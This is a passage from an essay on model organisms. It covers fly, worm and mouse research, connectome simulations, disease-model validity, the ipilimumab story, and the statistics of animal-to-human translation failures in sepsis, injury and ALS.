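However, repeating a screen cannot reveal a gene that the method cannot detect. A mother supplies her egg with products of her own genes, and these can keep a mutant embryo developing normally past the stage at which its defect would have shown. *The iBeetle large-scale RNAi screen reveals gene functions for insect development* (2015) gives an idea of how much this matters. In the flour beetle *Tribolium*, researchers silenced genes in mother and embryo together. Of the genes whose loss was lethal, 58% were lethal at the embryonic stage, compared with 20% in the fly screens. Fly geneticists had anticipated part of the problem and run separate screens for mutations in the mother, which found about 30 more patterning genes.

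### The same genes in vertebrates

Some of the oldest fly mutants have a normal body part in the wrong place. *Antennapedia* mutants can grow legs where their antennae should be, and *bithorax* mutants have wings in place of the small organs that flies use for balance. Molecular biologists isolated these genes in the early 1980s and found that they share a stretch of DNA, the homeobox, which encodes the part of the protein that binds to DNA. They soon found homeoboxes in frogs, mice and humans. The homeobox genes that give each region of the body its identity are called Hox genes. In flies and mice, they lie along the chromosome in roughly the same order as the regions they control.

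In 1990 Jarema Malicki, Klaus Schughart and William McGinnis tested whether similar genes in different animals also have similar functions. They put a mouse Hox gene into flies and switched it on where it would not normally be active. The flies developed legs in place of antennae, much like *Antennapedia* mutants. These were fly legs, because the mouse protein only selected which of the fly's own developmental programmes ran.

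The screens also identified many components of the pathways that cells use to signal to their neighbours, including Notch, Hedgehog and Wnt, all of which vertebrate embryos also use. *Modeling congenital disease and inborn errors of development in Drosophila melanogaster* (2016) describes most of the genes from the screens as having comparable functions throughout the animal kingdom. This holds for what the proteins do in a cell, but less well for the structures they help to build. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard point out that vertebrates form their segments differently from flies. The Toll pathway, which determines which side of a fly embryo becomes the belly, also helps to defend most animals against infection, and patterning embryos is not its main role in other species.

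### Every cell in a worm

Brenner wrote in 1963 that the classical problems of molecular biology were solved or soon would be, and that he wanted to "tame a small metazoan organism", meaning a many-celled animal, to study development. It had to breed quickly, be small enough to keep in large numbers like a microbe, and have so few cells that someone could trace them all. He chose the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which eats *E. coli* and completes its life cycle in three or four days.

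Most of these worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, which saves much of the labour of a fly screen. If a worm has one mutant copy of a gene, about a quarter of the offspring it produces without mating will have two. Worms also survive freezing, so laboratories can store mutants. Brenner's first screen, published in 1974, identified about 100 genes, mostly from mutants that moved badly or had an odd shape.

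John Sulston and his colleagues meanwhile watched living worms under the microscope and recorded every cell division from the fertilised egg to the adult. They found nearly the same sequence of divisions in every animal. A newly hatched hermaphrodite has 558 body cells and an adult has 959, not counting the cells that produce eggs and sperm. Development generates 1,090 body cells, but the same 131 die each time.

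Robert Horvitz and his colleagues could look for a particular extra cell in the worm, whereas in most animals a few surviving cells would go unnoticed. They found that mutations in two genes, *ced-3* and *ced-4*, kept alive nearly all of the 131 cells that normally die, so those deaths were caused by the cells' own genes rather than by injury or lack of support. A third gene, *ced-9*, had the opposite role, and without it, cells that should have lived also died.

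Cancer researchers had found a human gene with a similar effect, *BCL2*. A chromosome rearrangement makes it overactive in a common type of lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. David Vaux had shown that *BCL2* keeps blood cells alive when they would otherwise die. In 1992 Vaux, Irving Weissman and Stuart Kim put the human gene into worms, and fewer of the worms' cells died. Two years later Michael Hengartner and Horvitz reported that *ced-9* resembles *BCL2* in sequence, and that *BCL2* can partly replace *ced-9* in worms that lack it.

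This is much stronger evidence than sequence similarity, since the human protein had to work with the worm's own proteins. But it did not show that the two pathways are identical. In worms, CED-9 inhibits CED-4 directly, whereas in human cells BCL2 acts mainly by stopping mitochondria from leaking a protein that would activate the human counterpart of CED-4. Researchers had to study mammalian cells to discover that step.

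### A wiring diagram without the weights

An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. To map their connections, John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Brenner cut worms into thousands of extremely thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each nerve fibre from one picture to the next. Their 1986 paper listed about 5,000 chemical synapses (where one neuron releases a substance that affects another), about 600 gap junctions (where electric current passes directly between neurons) and about 2,000 connections to muscles.

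Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used this wiring to explain how worms back away from a touch on the head. They picked out the neurons that seemed to link touch to movement, then killed them with a laser to see whether the response disappeared. So the diagram was very good at suggesting which experiments to do. But nobody could work out from it what a worm would do next, and a simple model of a neuron helps to explain why:

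τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i relative to its resting level, τ sets how quickly that voltage changes, Iᵢ is any sensory input, and f describes how a neuron's output depends on its voltage. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. The 1986 diagram shows which weights are not zero, but not their sizes or, in most cases, their signs. Researchers who study small artificial networks have every weight.

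Filling in the weights would still not be enough, because neurons also communicate outside the wiring. They release small proteins and other chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of these chemical signals.

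The weights can change from one moment to the next as well. Hunger, for example, alters how a worm reacts to the same smell. In 2015, Cornelia Bargmann's group found that an odour could reliably activate a sensory neuron yet have variable effects further along the circuit, depending on the activity of the rest of the network. A fixed table of connections cannot capture this variation without a record of the worm's current state.

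In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a far larger diagram, covering the whole brain of an adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people corrected its mistakes. Software can also estimate from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and so make a reasonable guess at whether the neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation from little more than the diagram and these guesses. They gave every neuron the same simple rule and made the strength of each connection proportional to its number of synapses. Stimulating the simulated neurons that taste sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's other predictions about feeding and grooming.

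That result is better than the worm's history would suggest. But it concerns fairly direct routes from sensation to movement, where hunger and memory may matter less.

More recent simulations have extended the approach to movement. In 2025 Sarah Pugliese and colleagues simulated the fly's nerve cord, roughly its spinal cord, and looked for neurons from the brain that set off a rhythm in the legs. For one of these neurons, they could cut the circuit down to three neurons and still get the rhythm. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed. The brain model supplied only a few commands and separate controllers worked out the leg movements, so much of what looks lifelike in the demonstration did not come from the fly's wiring.

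Simulations of the worm face a similar difficulty. BAAIWorm, which researchers in Beijing published in December 2024, combines detailed models of 136 neurons with a body in simulated fluid, and the worm zigzags towards food. But almost four decades after the wiring diagram, the developers still had to tune the connection strengths to match activity recorded from a working nervous system, because the diagram leaves out information the simulation needs.

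### Are convenient species typical?

Fast, uniform development made the fly and the worm useful, but Jessica Bolker argued in 1995 that it also makes them unrepresentative. Choosing species that mature quickly and develop the same way every time gives biologists a small, biased sample and encourages them to underrate the influence of the environment. In many turtles, for instance, nest temperature determines the sex of the hatchlings. In 2007, Ronald Jenner and Matthew Wills made a related criticism of the few species that dominate developmental biology, and argued that researchers studying the evolution of development should choose species to suit their questions.

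The fly is a good example of the problem. Vieira and Nunes-da-Fonseca (2026), in *From candidate genes to omics*, describe its development as an "extreme" strategy. The fly specifies most of its segments almost at once, while the embryo is still a single compartment with many nuclei. Proteins can therefore spread from one end and form a gradient, and a gradient of the protein made from the gene *bicoid* marks out the head and thorax. Most insects instead pattern the front of the body first, then add the remaining segments one by one, and most have no *bicoid*. The beetle *Tribolium* has many of the fly's segmentation genes, but in the beetle three of them form a kind of clock that the fly does not use.

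The worm's fixed lineage isn't typical even of nematodes. In the marine species *Enoplus brevis*, the fates of the early cells vary between embryos.

Defenders of the standard species can accept all of this and reply that the bias affects some conclusions much more than others. Conclusions about which genes and pathways are involved have mostly held for other species. Spiders express several of the fly's segmentation genes in stripes, although their embryos are organised very differently. Flies rely mainly on the Toll pathway to tell belly from back, while the wasp *Nasonia* relies almost entirely on another, called BMP, but both pathways occur across the insects. Biologists also needed one thoroughly studied insect to discover how the others differ. Nobody would have noticed that beetles lack *bicoid* if fly geneticists had not found it first. Sequencing, gene silencing and gene editing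 now let researchers test a finding in species that nobody could have used for a genetic screen in 1980.

This reply is convincing only for genes that the fly uses. For years, researchers studied other insects largely by looking for counterparts of known fly genes. Vieira and Nunes-da-Fonseca describe a recent study of the milkweed bug *Oncopeltus* that surveyed the bug's active genes more broadly and found *Blimp1*, which the bug needs to form alternate segments. Flies also have the gene, but it has no such role in them, so even a perfect fly screen for segmentation genes would have missed it.

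## The mouse as a model of human disease

Biologists mostly used flies and worms to learn how a mechanism works. They use mice for this too, but medical researchers also use mice to predict whether a treatment will help a patient, and that takes more than a shared mechanism. When Horvitz's group found genes that make worm cells die, the finding was useful as long as human cells had similar genes, even if those genes had stronger or weaker effects in people. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know how much it helps, at what dose and with what side effects, and any of these can differ between a mouse and a person even when the mechanism is the same. Steel's comparative process tracing would not answer these questions, because it gives only the direction of an effect.

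### Making a standard mouse

Clarence Cook Little began studying coat colour in mice in 1907, as a Harvard undergraduate working under William Castle. According to Staats in *The Laboratory Mouse*, Little obtained a pair of mice with three recessive colour genes two years later and mated their descendants brother to sister for more than 20 generations. This produced DBA, the first inbred strain.

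Inbreeding works because relatives often pass on the same version of a gene. Let Hₜ be the chance that an animal in generation t has two different versions of a given gene. Under repeated brother–sister mating,

Hₜ₊₂ = ½Hₜ₊₁ + ¼Hₜ

so H soon falls by about 19% per generation. After 20 generations only about 1.4% of the original variation is left, and animals of the same sex are nearly as alike as identical twins.

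Little wanted such mice for cancer research. Cancer appears late in life and depends partly on the environment, so he reasoned that its inheritance would be easier to study in animals with little other genetic variation. The historian Karen Rader recounts in Cabinet how he explained the idea to Roscoe Jackson, president of the Hudson Motor Car Company, during a summer in Maine. Jackson liked the idea of making biology as repeatable as an assembly line. He and his colleagues paid for a laboratory at Bar Harbor, which opened in 1929, two weeks after the stock market crashed, and then lost most of its funding.

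Little saved the Jackson Laboratory by selling mice. His 1933 catalogue offered ten stocks at ten cents a mouse, with the tumour rate of each. About 90% of C3H mice developed breast tumours, compared with 13% of CBA mice, and strain A had a similarly high rate of lung tumours. The laboratory bred some of these strains only for customers. In 1937 Little promoted inbred mice to Congress, and one of the first grants under the new National Cancer Institute Act subsidised their production. The laboratory distributed 110,000 mice in 1939 and was raising two million a year by the mid-1960s.

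Rader concludes that the mouse's suitability for research was "not pre-determined, but engineered". Engineering an animal for convenience can make it less like a patient. The C3H strain was useful because nearly every female developed a tumour, which is not true of women. In 1936 John Bittner, at the Jackson Laboratory, traced much of the high tumour rate in such strains to something in the mothers' milk, later found to be a virus. Researchers have not established that any similar virus causes breast cancer in people.

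The practical benefit of uniformity is smaller experiments. Suppose a treatment changes some measurement by δ on average, and the measurement varies between animals with standard deviation σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

animals in each group. If inbreeding halves σ, a quarter as many animals will do. Other laboratories can also order the same strain and repeat the experiment.

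### Breaking a chosen gene

Little could select for tumours, but he could not choose which genes caused them until that became possible in the 1980s. Martin Evans and Matthew Kaufman grew stem cells from early mouse embryos in a dish, and Mario Capecchi and Oliver Smithies developed ways to alter a chosen gene in such cells. The experimenter adds DNA that matches the gene except for a deliberate defect. A few cells swap the defective version into their chromosomes. The experimenter picks out those cells and injects them into an early embryo, which grows into a mouse made partly of altered cells. If some of its eggs or sperm come from those cells, its offspring can inherit the defect. Mating two carriers can then produce "knockout" mice, which have no working copy of the gene.

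Human geneticists could now identify the gene behind an inherited disease, and colleagues could break the same gene in a mouse. Geneticists identified the cystic fibrosis gene, *CFTR*, in 1989, and a group at the University of North Carolina reported a knockout mouse in 1992.

Disabling a human disease gene in mice did not always reproduce the disease. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* (McGill and Threadgill, 2023) describes two early disappointments. Children who inherit one defective copy of *RB1* often develop eye tumours, but mice with the equivalent defect do not, because a related gene protects them. In Lesch-Nyhan syndrome, people who lack the enzyme HPRT injure themselves, yet mice without it behave normally. Researchers suspected that a second enzyme was compensating, and a drug that blocks that enzyme made the mice injure themselves. But when another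 group knocked out the genes for both enzymes, the mice still had no symptoms, and nobody has fully explained why.

### Three tests of a disease model

Psychiatric disorders are harder to model in mice, because researchers usually don't know what causes the disorder and a mouse can't report how it feels. Paul Willner's *The validity of animal models of depression* (1984) set out three tests that researchers now use well beyond psychiatry.

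- **Face validity** is the degree to which the model resembles the disorder. Willner asked for several matching symptoms, specific to depression, and no features that doctors never see in patients.
- **Construct validity** is the degree to which the model and the disorder have the same underlying causes and processes. Willner required that the behaviour in the animal and the symptom in the patient be homologous, and that good evidence and theory connect the symptom to depression.
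- **Predictive validity** is the degree to which treatments have the same effects in the model and in patients. The model should respond to drugs that work, ignore drugs that don't, and rank their potency correctly.

Willner reviewed 18 models and judged that only six could meet all three standards. One was learned helplessness, in which animals that have received inescapable electric shocks later fail to escape shocks even when they can. According to *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022), Willner thought it did well on predictive validity, since several types of antidepressant reversed the helplessness and the ineffective drugs researchers had tried did not. Its face validity was weaker because helplessness also occurs in other psychiatric disorders.

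Researchers disagree about which test matters most. Belzung and Lemoine report in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* (2011) that Mark Geyer and Athina Markou put predictive validity first, while Martin Sarter and John Bruno put construct validity well ahead of the other two. The case for predictive validity is strong for a company that wants to rank new drugs, but researchers can check it only with treatments that already work in people. A model tested only on existing drugs may be useful mainly for finding more drugs of the same kind.

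The cystic fibrosis mouse shows that the three tests can give different results. *CFTR* encodes a channel that carries chloride out of cells. When the channel fails in people, mucus in the lungs dries out and traps bacteria, and the resulting lung disease is the most serious part of the illness. The knockout mouse has the same broken gene, so its construct validity is about as high as it could be at the level of the original cause.

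The face validity of the *CFTR* knockout mouse depends on the organ. *Animal Models of Cystic Fibrosis Pathology* (Lavelle, White and colleagues, 2016) reports that the mice have severe intestinal blockages, which kill many of them, but generally no spontaneous lung disease. One likely reason is that mice have another chloride channel that partly compensates for the missing one. When breeders moved the knockout onto an inbred background without this second channel, the mice did develop lung disease. Another mouse's airways fill with mucus much like a patient's, but the genetic cause is different. Its *CFTR* is intact, and it overproduces part of a sodium channel.

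Predictive validity depends on the type of drug. Ivacaftor, which helps the CFTR channel to open, improved lung function by about 10% in patients with one *CFTR* mutation. It is also part of a combination treatment for the most common mutation. In *Differential thermostability and response to cystic fibrosis transmembrane conductance regulator potentiators* (2019), Bose, Bijvelds and colleagues put mouse and human channels with that mutation into cultured cells. Ivacaftor and seven other drugs of its type worked on the human channel, but none worked on the mouse channel. Fifteen drugs of another type, which help the channel to reach the cell surface, worked on both. The study used cells rather than live mice, and earlier experiments with ivacaftor had given conflicting results. Still, anyone who relied on the mouse channel to choose drugs could easily have rejected ivacaftor.

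The same experiments also weaken the claim to construct validity. The mutation makes the human channel open much less often but had no such effect on the mouse channel, so the same mutation can cause different defects in the two species.

Pigs and ferrets without working *CFTR* do develop lung disease. But an animal model can also be more severe than the human disease. All of the pigs are born with a blocked intestine, compared with about 13–17% of human infants with cystic fibrosis.

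### From mouse tumours to a melanoma drug

The drug ipilimumab is based on a mechanism that mice and people share. T cells, white blood cells that can kill tumours, need two signals before they attack. One comes when the T cell recognises a fragment of abnormal protein, and the other when CD28, a protein on the T cell, binds to a protein called B7 on another cell. In 1987 French researchers discovered CTLA-4, a relative of CD28 that also binds B7. Immunologists at first thought that it too activated T cells, but by 1995 James Allison's laboratory and others had evidence that it inhibits them.

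Dana Leach, Matthew Krummel and Allison then tried blocking CTLA-4 with an antibody. Science in the Classroom's *Cutting the brake lines*, an annotated version of their 1996 paper, describes the experiment. They injected four million colon cancer cells under the skin of inbred BALB/c mice, in groups of five. Tumours grew in all the untreated mice and all those given an antibody against CD28, and the researchers had to kill these mice by day 35. All five mice given the antibody against CTLA-4 rejected their tumours and were still tumour-free after 90 days.

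In a follow-up experiment, the researchers tested for immune memory by injecting cured mice with fresh cancer cells 70 days after the first injection. By day 14 only one of the five had a detectable tumour, compared with all five mice that had never had the cancer. In another experiment, they waited a week before starting treatment, by which time most of the mice had tumours large enough to feel. The antibody still slowed tumour growth, and two of five mice were tumour-free after 30 days. It also worked against a different cancer in a different strain of mice, though only two of those five stayed free of tumours.

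The results were less consistent than the first experiment suggests. With half as many cancer cells, three of five treated mice stayed tumour-free, and with a quarter as many, four of five developed growing tumours. The treatment oddly did worse against fewer cells, and the paper does not explain why. Later researchers found that some mouse cancers responded only if the mice also received a vaccine made from tumour cells.

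*Six events that shaped antibody approvals in oncology* describes how the company Medarex licensed the work and made a human antibody, later named ipilimumab, when many companies were wary of immune treatments because earlier ones had failed. In an early trial by the US National Cancer Institute, tumours shrank in three of 14 patients with advanced melanoma, an effect in the same direction as in mice.

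The size of the effect was quite different in patients. The decisive trial enrolled 676 people whose melanoma had progressed despite earlier treatment. *The use of immunotherapy in the treatment of melanoma* reports that tumours shrank substantially in 10.9% of those who received ipilimumab alone, compared with 1.5% of those who received only a vaccine. Median survival rose from 6.4 to 10.1 months, and two-year survival rose from 14% to 24%. Adding the vaccine to ipilimumab did not help, although a different vaccine had helped in some of the mice. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in March 2011, 15 years after the mouse paper.

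Some patients did far better than the median. *Immune responses and immunotherapeutic approaches in the treatment against cancer* cites a pooled analysis of 1,861 patients in which survival levelled off at 21% from about the third year. The immune memory in the cured mice had been a reason to hope for lasting benefits, but no one could have predicted from the mice what fraction of patients would have them.

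The dose also had to be settled in people. The mice received 100 micrograms per injection, or about 5 milligrams per kilogram for a 20-gram mouse, which falls between the two main doses that doctors later compared, 3 and 10 milligrams per kilogram. *Overall survival at 5 years of follow-up in a phase III trial* reports that patients lived for a median of 15.7 months on the higher dose and 11.5 on the lower, but that the treatment caused severe side effects in 36% of patients on the higher dose and 20% on the lower. The mouse experiments had put the dose in a sensible range, but they gave no way to weigh four more months of median survival against the added side effects.

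Mouse experiments had given some warning of the harm. Mice born without the CTLA-4 gene died young as their T cells multiplied and attacked their organs. But the 1996 paper mentions no side effects in the mice that received the antibody, and blocking a protein for a few weeks is much milder than lacking it for life. In the decisive trial, about 60% of patients on ipilimumab had immune side effects, 10–15% had severe ones, and 14 of the 676 patients died from causes related to the study drugs. Doctors learned to control most of these reactions with steroids and similar drugs.

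The mouse results also gave little guidance on which cancer to treat. The main tumour in the 1996 experiments was a colon cancer, but the first approval was for melanoma, and most human colon cancers respond poorly to drugs of this kind. Even a drug with the right target, tested in the right cancer, could fail. *CTLA-4 blockade with ipilimumab* reports that tremelimumab, another antibody against CTLA-4, failed in a large melanoma trial.

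### One genotype for many patients

One reason for the gap between five cures in five mice and a response in one patient in nine is that the mice were almost genetically identical and had the same tumour, grown from one line of cells. Genetically, the experiment was closer to treating one patient five times than to treating five patients.

A little algebra makes the cost clearer. Suppose a treatment's true effect varies from strain to strain around an average μ, with variance τ². An experimenter divides n treated and n untreated animals equally among k randomly chosen strains. The variance of the resulting estimate of μ is

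τ²/k + 2σ²/n

where σ² is again the variance between animals of the same strain. Inbreeding reduces σ², and using more animals shrinks the second term further. Neither affects the first term, which can only fall if the experimenter uses more strains. A large, precise experiment on one strain can therefore give a confident answer that is wrong for most other mice.

This has happened even with closely related strains. McGill and Threadgill describe two groups that removed the gene *Mapk9* from mice and gave them an overdose of paracetamol (acetaminophen). One group concluded that the gene protects the liver, and the other that it contributes to the damage. A later study traced the contradiction to differences between two substrains of C57BL/6, the most widely used laboratory mouse.

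A similar disagreement between strains had consequences for patients. An early report that removing the gene *Erbb3* protected mice from bowel tumours helped to justify developing drugs against its protein, but those drugs did little or nothing for people with bowel cancer. Researchers later found that removing the gene reduced the number of polyps in one strain and increased it in another. McGill and Threadgill argue that testing a second strain first would have predicted the disappointing trials, and they recommend such tests before expensive trials. This slightly overstates what the mice could have shown. Opposite results in two strains would have warned researchers that the effect depends on genotype, but would not have shown which strain most patients resemble.

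Adding strains also helps less if they are all closely related. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Jackson Lab* (2007) reported that about 92% of the classical strains' DNA came from a single Western European subspecies, and that those strains had a quarter of the genetic diversity of a broader set of 15 strains. At the time, the Jackson Laboratory and Oak Ridge National Laboratory were trying to breed about 1,000 new inbred strains from more varied ancestors. Most of the lines died out before they were fully inbred, often because the males were infertile.

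## Why treatments that work in animals fail in people

Ipilimumab counts as a success, though it took 15 years to get from five cured mice to an approved drug. Most treatments that work in animals never reach patients. Researchers disagree about how many are lost, partly because they count the losses differently, and even more about why.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) made the broadest count of translation, the passage of a treatment from animal experiments to use in people, in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. They collected 122 published reviews that aimed to assess translation, covering 54 diseases and 367 treatments, including surgery and diets as well as drugs. For each treatment, they looked up the first animal study, the first study in people, the first randomised trial (in which chance decides who gets the treatment) and any approval.

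The main figures cover the 281 treatments first tried in animals at least ten years earlier, because newer ones may not have had time to win approval. Of these 281, 50% reached some study in people, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% were approved.

| Stage | Treatments that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Animal study | 281 | |
| Any human study | about 140 | 50% |
| Randomised trial | about 112 | 80% |
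| Approval | about 14 | 12.5% |

The largest group, about 140 treatments, dropped out before anyone gave them to a patient, so nobody knows whether the animal results would have held in people. Few dropped out between the first human study and a randomised trial. The dropout rate was highest at the last step, where seven out of eight of the remaining treatments dropped out. By then a treatment had usually looked promising enough for someone to fund a randomised trial in people, so early human studies must often have been misleading too.

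The 5% approval rate also depends on the mix of diseases. Treatments for stroke, cardiac arrest and other circulatory conditions made up 166 of the 281, and about 1% of those won approval. Among the other 115, the rate was roughly 10%. The overall rate may also be biased upward, since people are more likely to review translation in a field where something has translated. For 49 treatments, the first human study came before the first animal study, so the animal work can't have been the reason for trying them in people.

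### How 86% and 5% can both be true

The same paper reports 86% concordance, or agreement, between positive results in animals and in people. Defenders of animal research can cite this figure, while critics can cite the 5%.

The 86% comes from 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each. Of the animal studies, 1,181 out of 1,496 were positive (79%), compared with 317 out of 515 clinical studies (62%) and 111 out of 220 randomised trials (50%). For each treatment, Ineichen and colleagues calculated

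(share of human studies that were positive) ÷ (share of animal studies that were positive)

and the pooled average of these ratios was 0.86. The same division using the overall totals gives 0.78, or 0.64 if only randomised trials count on the human side.

This ratio compares two success rates, and it can be high even when animal results are useless for choosing between treatments. Suppose treatment A succeeds in 80% of animal studies and 40% of human studies, while treatment B does the reverse. Their ratios are ½ and 2. Statisticians average ratios on a logarithmic scale, so with equal weights these two average to 1, which is perfect concordance by this measure. Yet anyone who relied on the animal studies would have picked the worse treatment for people.

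The 86% also excludes treatments that were never tested in people. A positive study is also much easier to achieve than approval. Studies could count as positive on secondary outcomes as well as primary ones, and the count relied on each research team's own conclusion about its trial, which can be too favorable. For circulatory diseases the ratio was 0.88 and the approval rate 1%, while for cancer the ratio was only 0.66 and the approval rate 20%. The cancer figures are based on very few treatments (three for the ratio and 15 for the approval rate), but they are still a good reason not to use concordance to predict success.

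In *The 5% Problem*, Sueur (2026) objects that selective reporting inflates the 86%. Unpublished failures probably make both success rates too high, but they would inflate the ratio only if the problem were worse in human studies. If it were worse in animal studies, the true ratio would be higher than 86%.

*Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 121 publications on how well animal results agree with human ones and found reported success rates from 0 to 100%. Some of the spread comes from the choice of measure. In one data set on rats, dogs and people, 68% of positive animal findings also held in people, 79% of negative ones did, and the overall accuracy was 74%. A company deciding which drugs to take into trials needs the 68%, because it will mostly be acting on positive results.

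### Drugs for sudden injuries

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, September 2026) reports a narrower count with more discouraging results. It covers experiments on acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rats, mice and other small laboratory animals. It includes only treatments not yet in routine use and only studies published between 1990 and 2010, which left at least 15 years for the treatments to progress.

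Of the 1,257 studies, 251 (20%) led to trials in people. These studies included 100 treatments whose fate could be traced, 83 of them drugs. Only three of the 83 drugs (3.6%) became the first of their kind approved for the injury in question. Four more were approved with some qualification, for example because a similar drug had been approved first. Another 29 were approved only for a different condition, and 15 definitely failed in trials. The remaining 32 were unapproved or approved in only a few countries.

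Entwistle and colleagues present 3.6% as the true success rate in place of the usual 20%, but the two figures have different denominators. The 20% is a share of animal studies, while the 3.6% is a share of drugs that had already reached human trials. The closest comparison in the earlier count is the 12.5% at the last step. Including drugs that never entered a trial would lower the rate further. However, the 3.6% is based on only three successes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2% to 10.1%, and the definition of success is so strict that an old antibiotic such as minocycline could hardly have met it even if it had healed spinal cords.

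Even the treatments that looked best failed or gave inconclusive results in people. These were minocycline, cooling the body, erythropoietin and progesterone, which had the highest shares of animal studies leading to human trials. In 2014, two large trials of progesterone for brain injury, with 882 and 1,195 patients, found that it was no better than a placebo.

The animal studies were often weak. Only 18% described an adequate method for randomly assigning animals to groups, and only 34% made it clear that the person judging the results did not know which animals had received the treatment.

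Entwistle and colleagues also found major safety concerns after approval for six of the seven drugs that had any kind of success. They added this analysis after the original protocol, and one of their criteria was large-scale litigation, which is an imperfect measure of harm. Some of the cases are still serious. Growth hormone, for example, had been tested in animals with burns. In a trial in critically ill adults, 44% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of the others.

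### The sepsis dispute

Researchers can measure the same thing in animals and patients to find where their biology diverges, which approval rates don't show. The answer can depend a lot on the method, as shown by a dispute over sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

By 2013 nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients had failed. *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) compared gene activity in white blood cells from people and mice. The human samples came from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns and four healthy volunteers who had received a small dose of endotoxin, a bacterial toxin. Each of the three corresponding mouse models had 16 treated animals and 16 controls.

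The analysis covered the 4,918 genes whose activity changed at least twofold in people and for which there were also measurements of a mouse counterpart. Injuries and burns had almost the same effect on these genes in people. R², the share of the variation in one set of changes that the other accounts for, was 0.91, and 97% of the genes changed in the same direction. Between people and mice, R² was never above 0.09, and only about 47–63% of the genes changed in the same direction, when chance alone would give 50%.

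Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalysed the same data and gave their paper nearly the same title, with "greatly" in place of "poorly". They included only genes that had changed significantly in both species. Of these, 77–93% changed in the same direction, and the rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.68.

A made-up example shows how both groups could be right about their numbers. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice 200 of them respond too, and 90% of those go the same way as in people. The other 800 do nothing in mice, but every measurement contains noise, so they will seem to drift slightly up or down, and about half will match the human direction by luck. Agreement across all 1,000 genes is then

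(180 + 400) / 1,000 = 58%

while among the 200 it is 90%. The first figure is within the range that Seok and colleagues reported and the second within the range that Takao and Miyakawa reported, though the imaginary mice are the same in both calculations.

Takao and Miyakawa's selection removes every gene that responds in patients but not in mice, and those are the genes where the model fails. It also can't help a researcher who has only mouse data, because it requires the human results. But part of the response is shared, and the selection alone doesn't explain the agreement. They selected genes that changed in both species, in either direction, so unrelated responses would have matched in direction only about half the time.

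Seok and colleagues had anticipated the objection that their choice of genes was biased against mice, so they repeated the analysis starting from genes that responded in mice. The correlations involving mice rose only slightly, to at most 0.22.

Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, avoided having to choose genes by using gene set enrichment analysis. This method ranks all the measured genes by how they changed and tests whether the members of a known pathway cluster near the top or bottom of the list, so nobody has to decide how large a change must be to count. The team then checked how well the inflammatory pathways that rose or fell in one data set predicted those in another, using eight human and nine mouse studies. The average predictive value was 61% between human studies, 48% between human and mouse studies, and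 44% between mouse studies, so the mouse studies agreed slightly better with the human studies than with each other.

The average hid large differences between mouse experiments. Results from mice injected with *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria, or whose bowels were punctured so that the contents leaked, matched most human studies about as well as the human studies matched one another. Results from mice given endotoxin by mouth, or pneumonia bacteria through the windpipe, did not correlate with human sepsis. Weidner and colleagues used the same data to select the best models and to measure how good they were, so the ranking needs to be tested on new data. Still, each way of making mice ill should be judged separately on how closely it resembles human sepsis.

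The experiments also differed in ways that no reanalysis could fix. Seok and colleagues report that gene activity returned towards normal within hours to four days in mice, but took one to six months or more in patients. Burns covered about half of a typical patient's body but only a quarter of a mouse's, because researchers could not reliably keep mice with larger burns alive. Per kilogram, the dose of endotoxin that kills a mouse is hundreds of thousands of times the dose that can put a person into shock. Ulrich Dirnagl (2013), a stroke researcher, pointed out on his blog that the measurements came from blood cells and did not cover mechanisms directly tied to the cause of the inflammation.

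*Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations* (2013), a commentary on the Seok paper, nevertheless generalised from it, saying there was no reason to expect better correlations in any other field. Shaw Warren, one of the Seok paper's lead authors, was more careful. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mice Aren't Men* (2013), he thought mice had been valuable for studying specific genes, pathways and mechanisms, but that extrapolating from them to complex human diseases was a problem.

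### Two drugs' worth of doubt: ALS and stroke

Resemblance matters only if the animal result is real. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and the standard mouse model carries many copies of a mutant human gene, *SOD1*. By 2008 at least 50 publications had described treatments that made these mice live longer. Only one drug, riluzole, also made patients live longer.

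Sean Scott and colleagues at the ALS Therapy Development Institute used records from more than 5,000 of the mice to find out what else affected survival. Males died sooner than females, littermates had similar lifespans, and some animals lived longer because they had lost copies of the mutant gene. In a small experiment, any of these could make a useless drug look effective. The team then retested eight published treatments, including minocycline and creatine, using more mice and matched littermates. None extended survival, and the team concluded that most of the published effects were probably noise.

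Minocycline's failure in ALS patients was therefore consistent with the results of careful mouse experiments. Those experiments ruled out drugs that had raised false hopes, but they also missed riluzole, which was one of the eight drugs tested and the only one that helped people.

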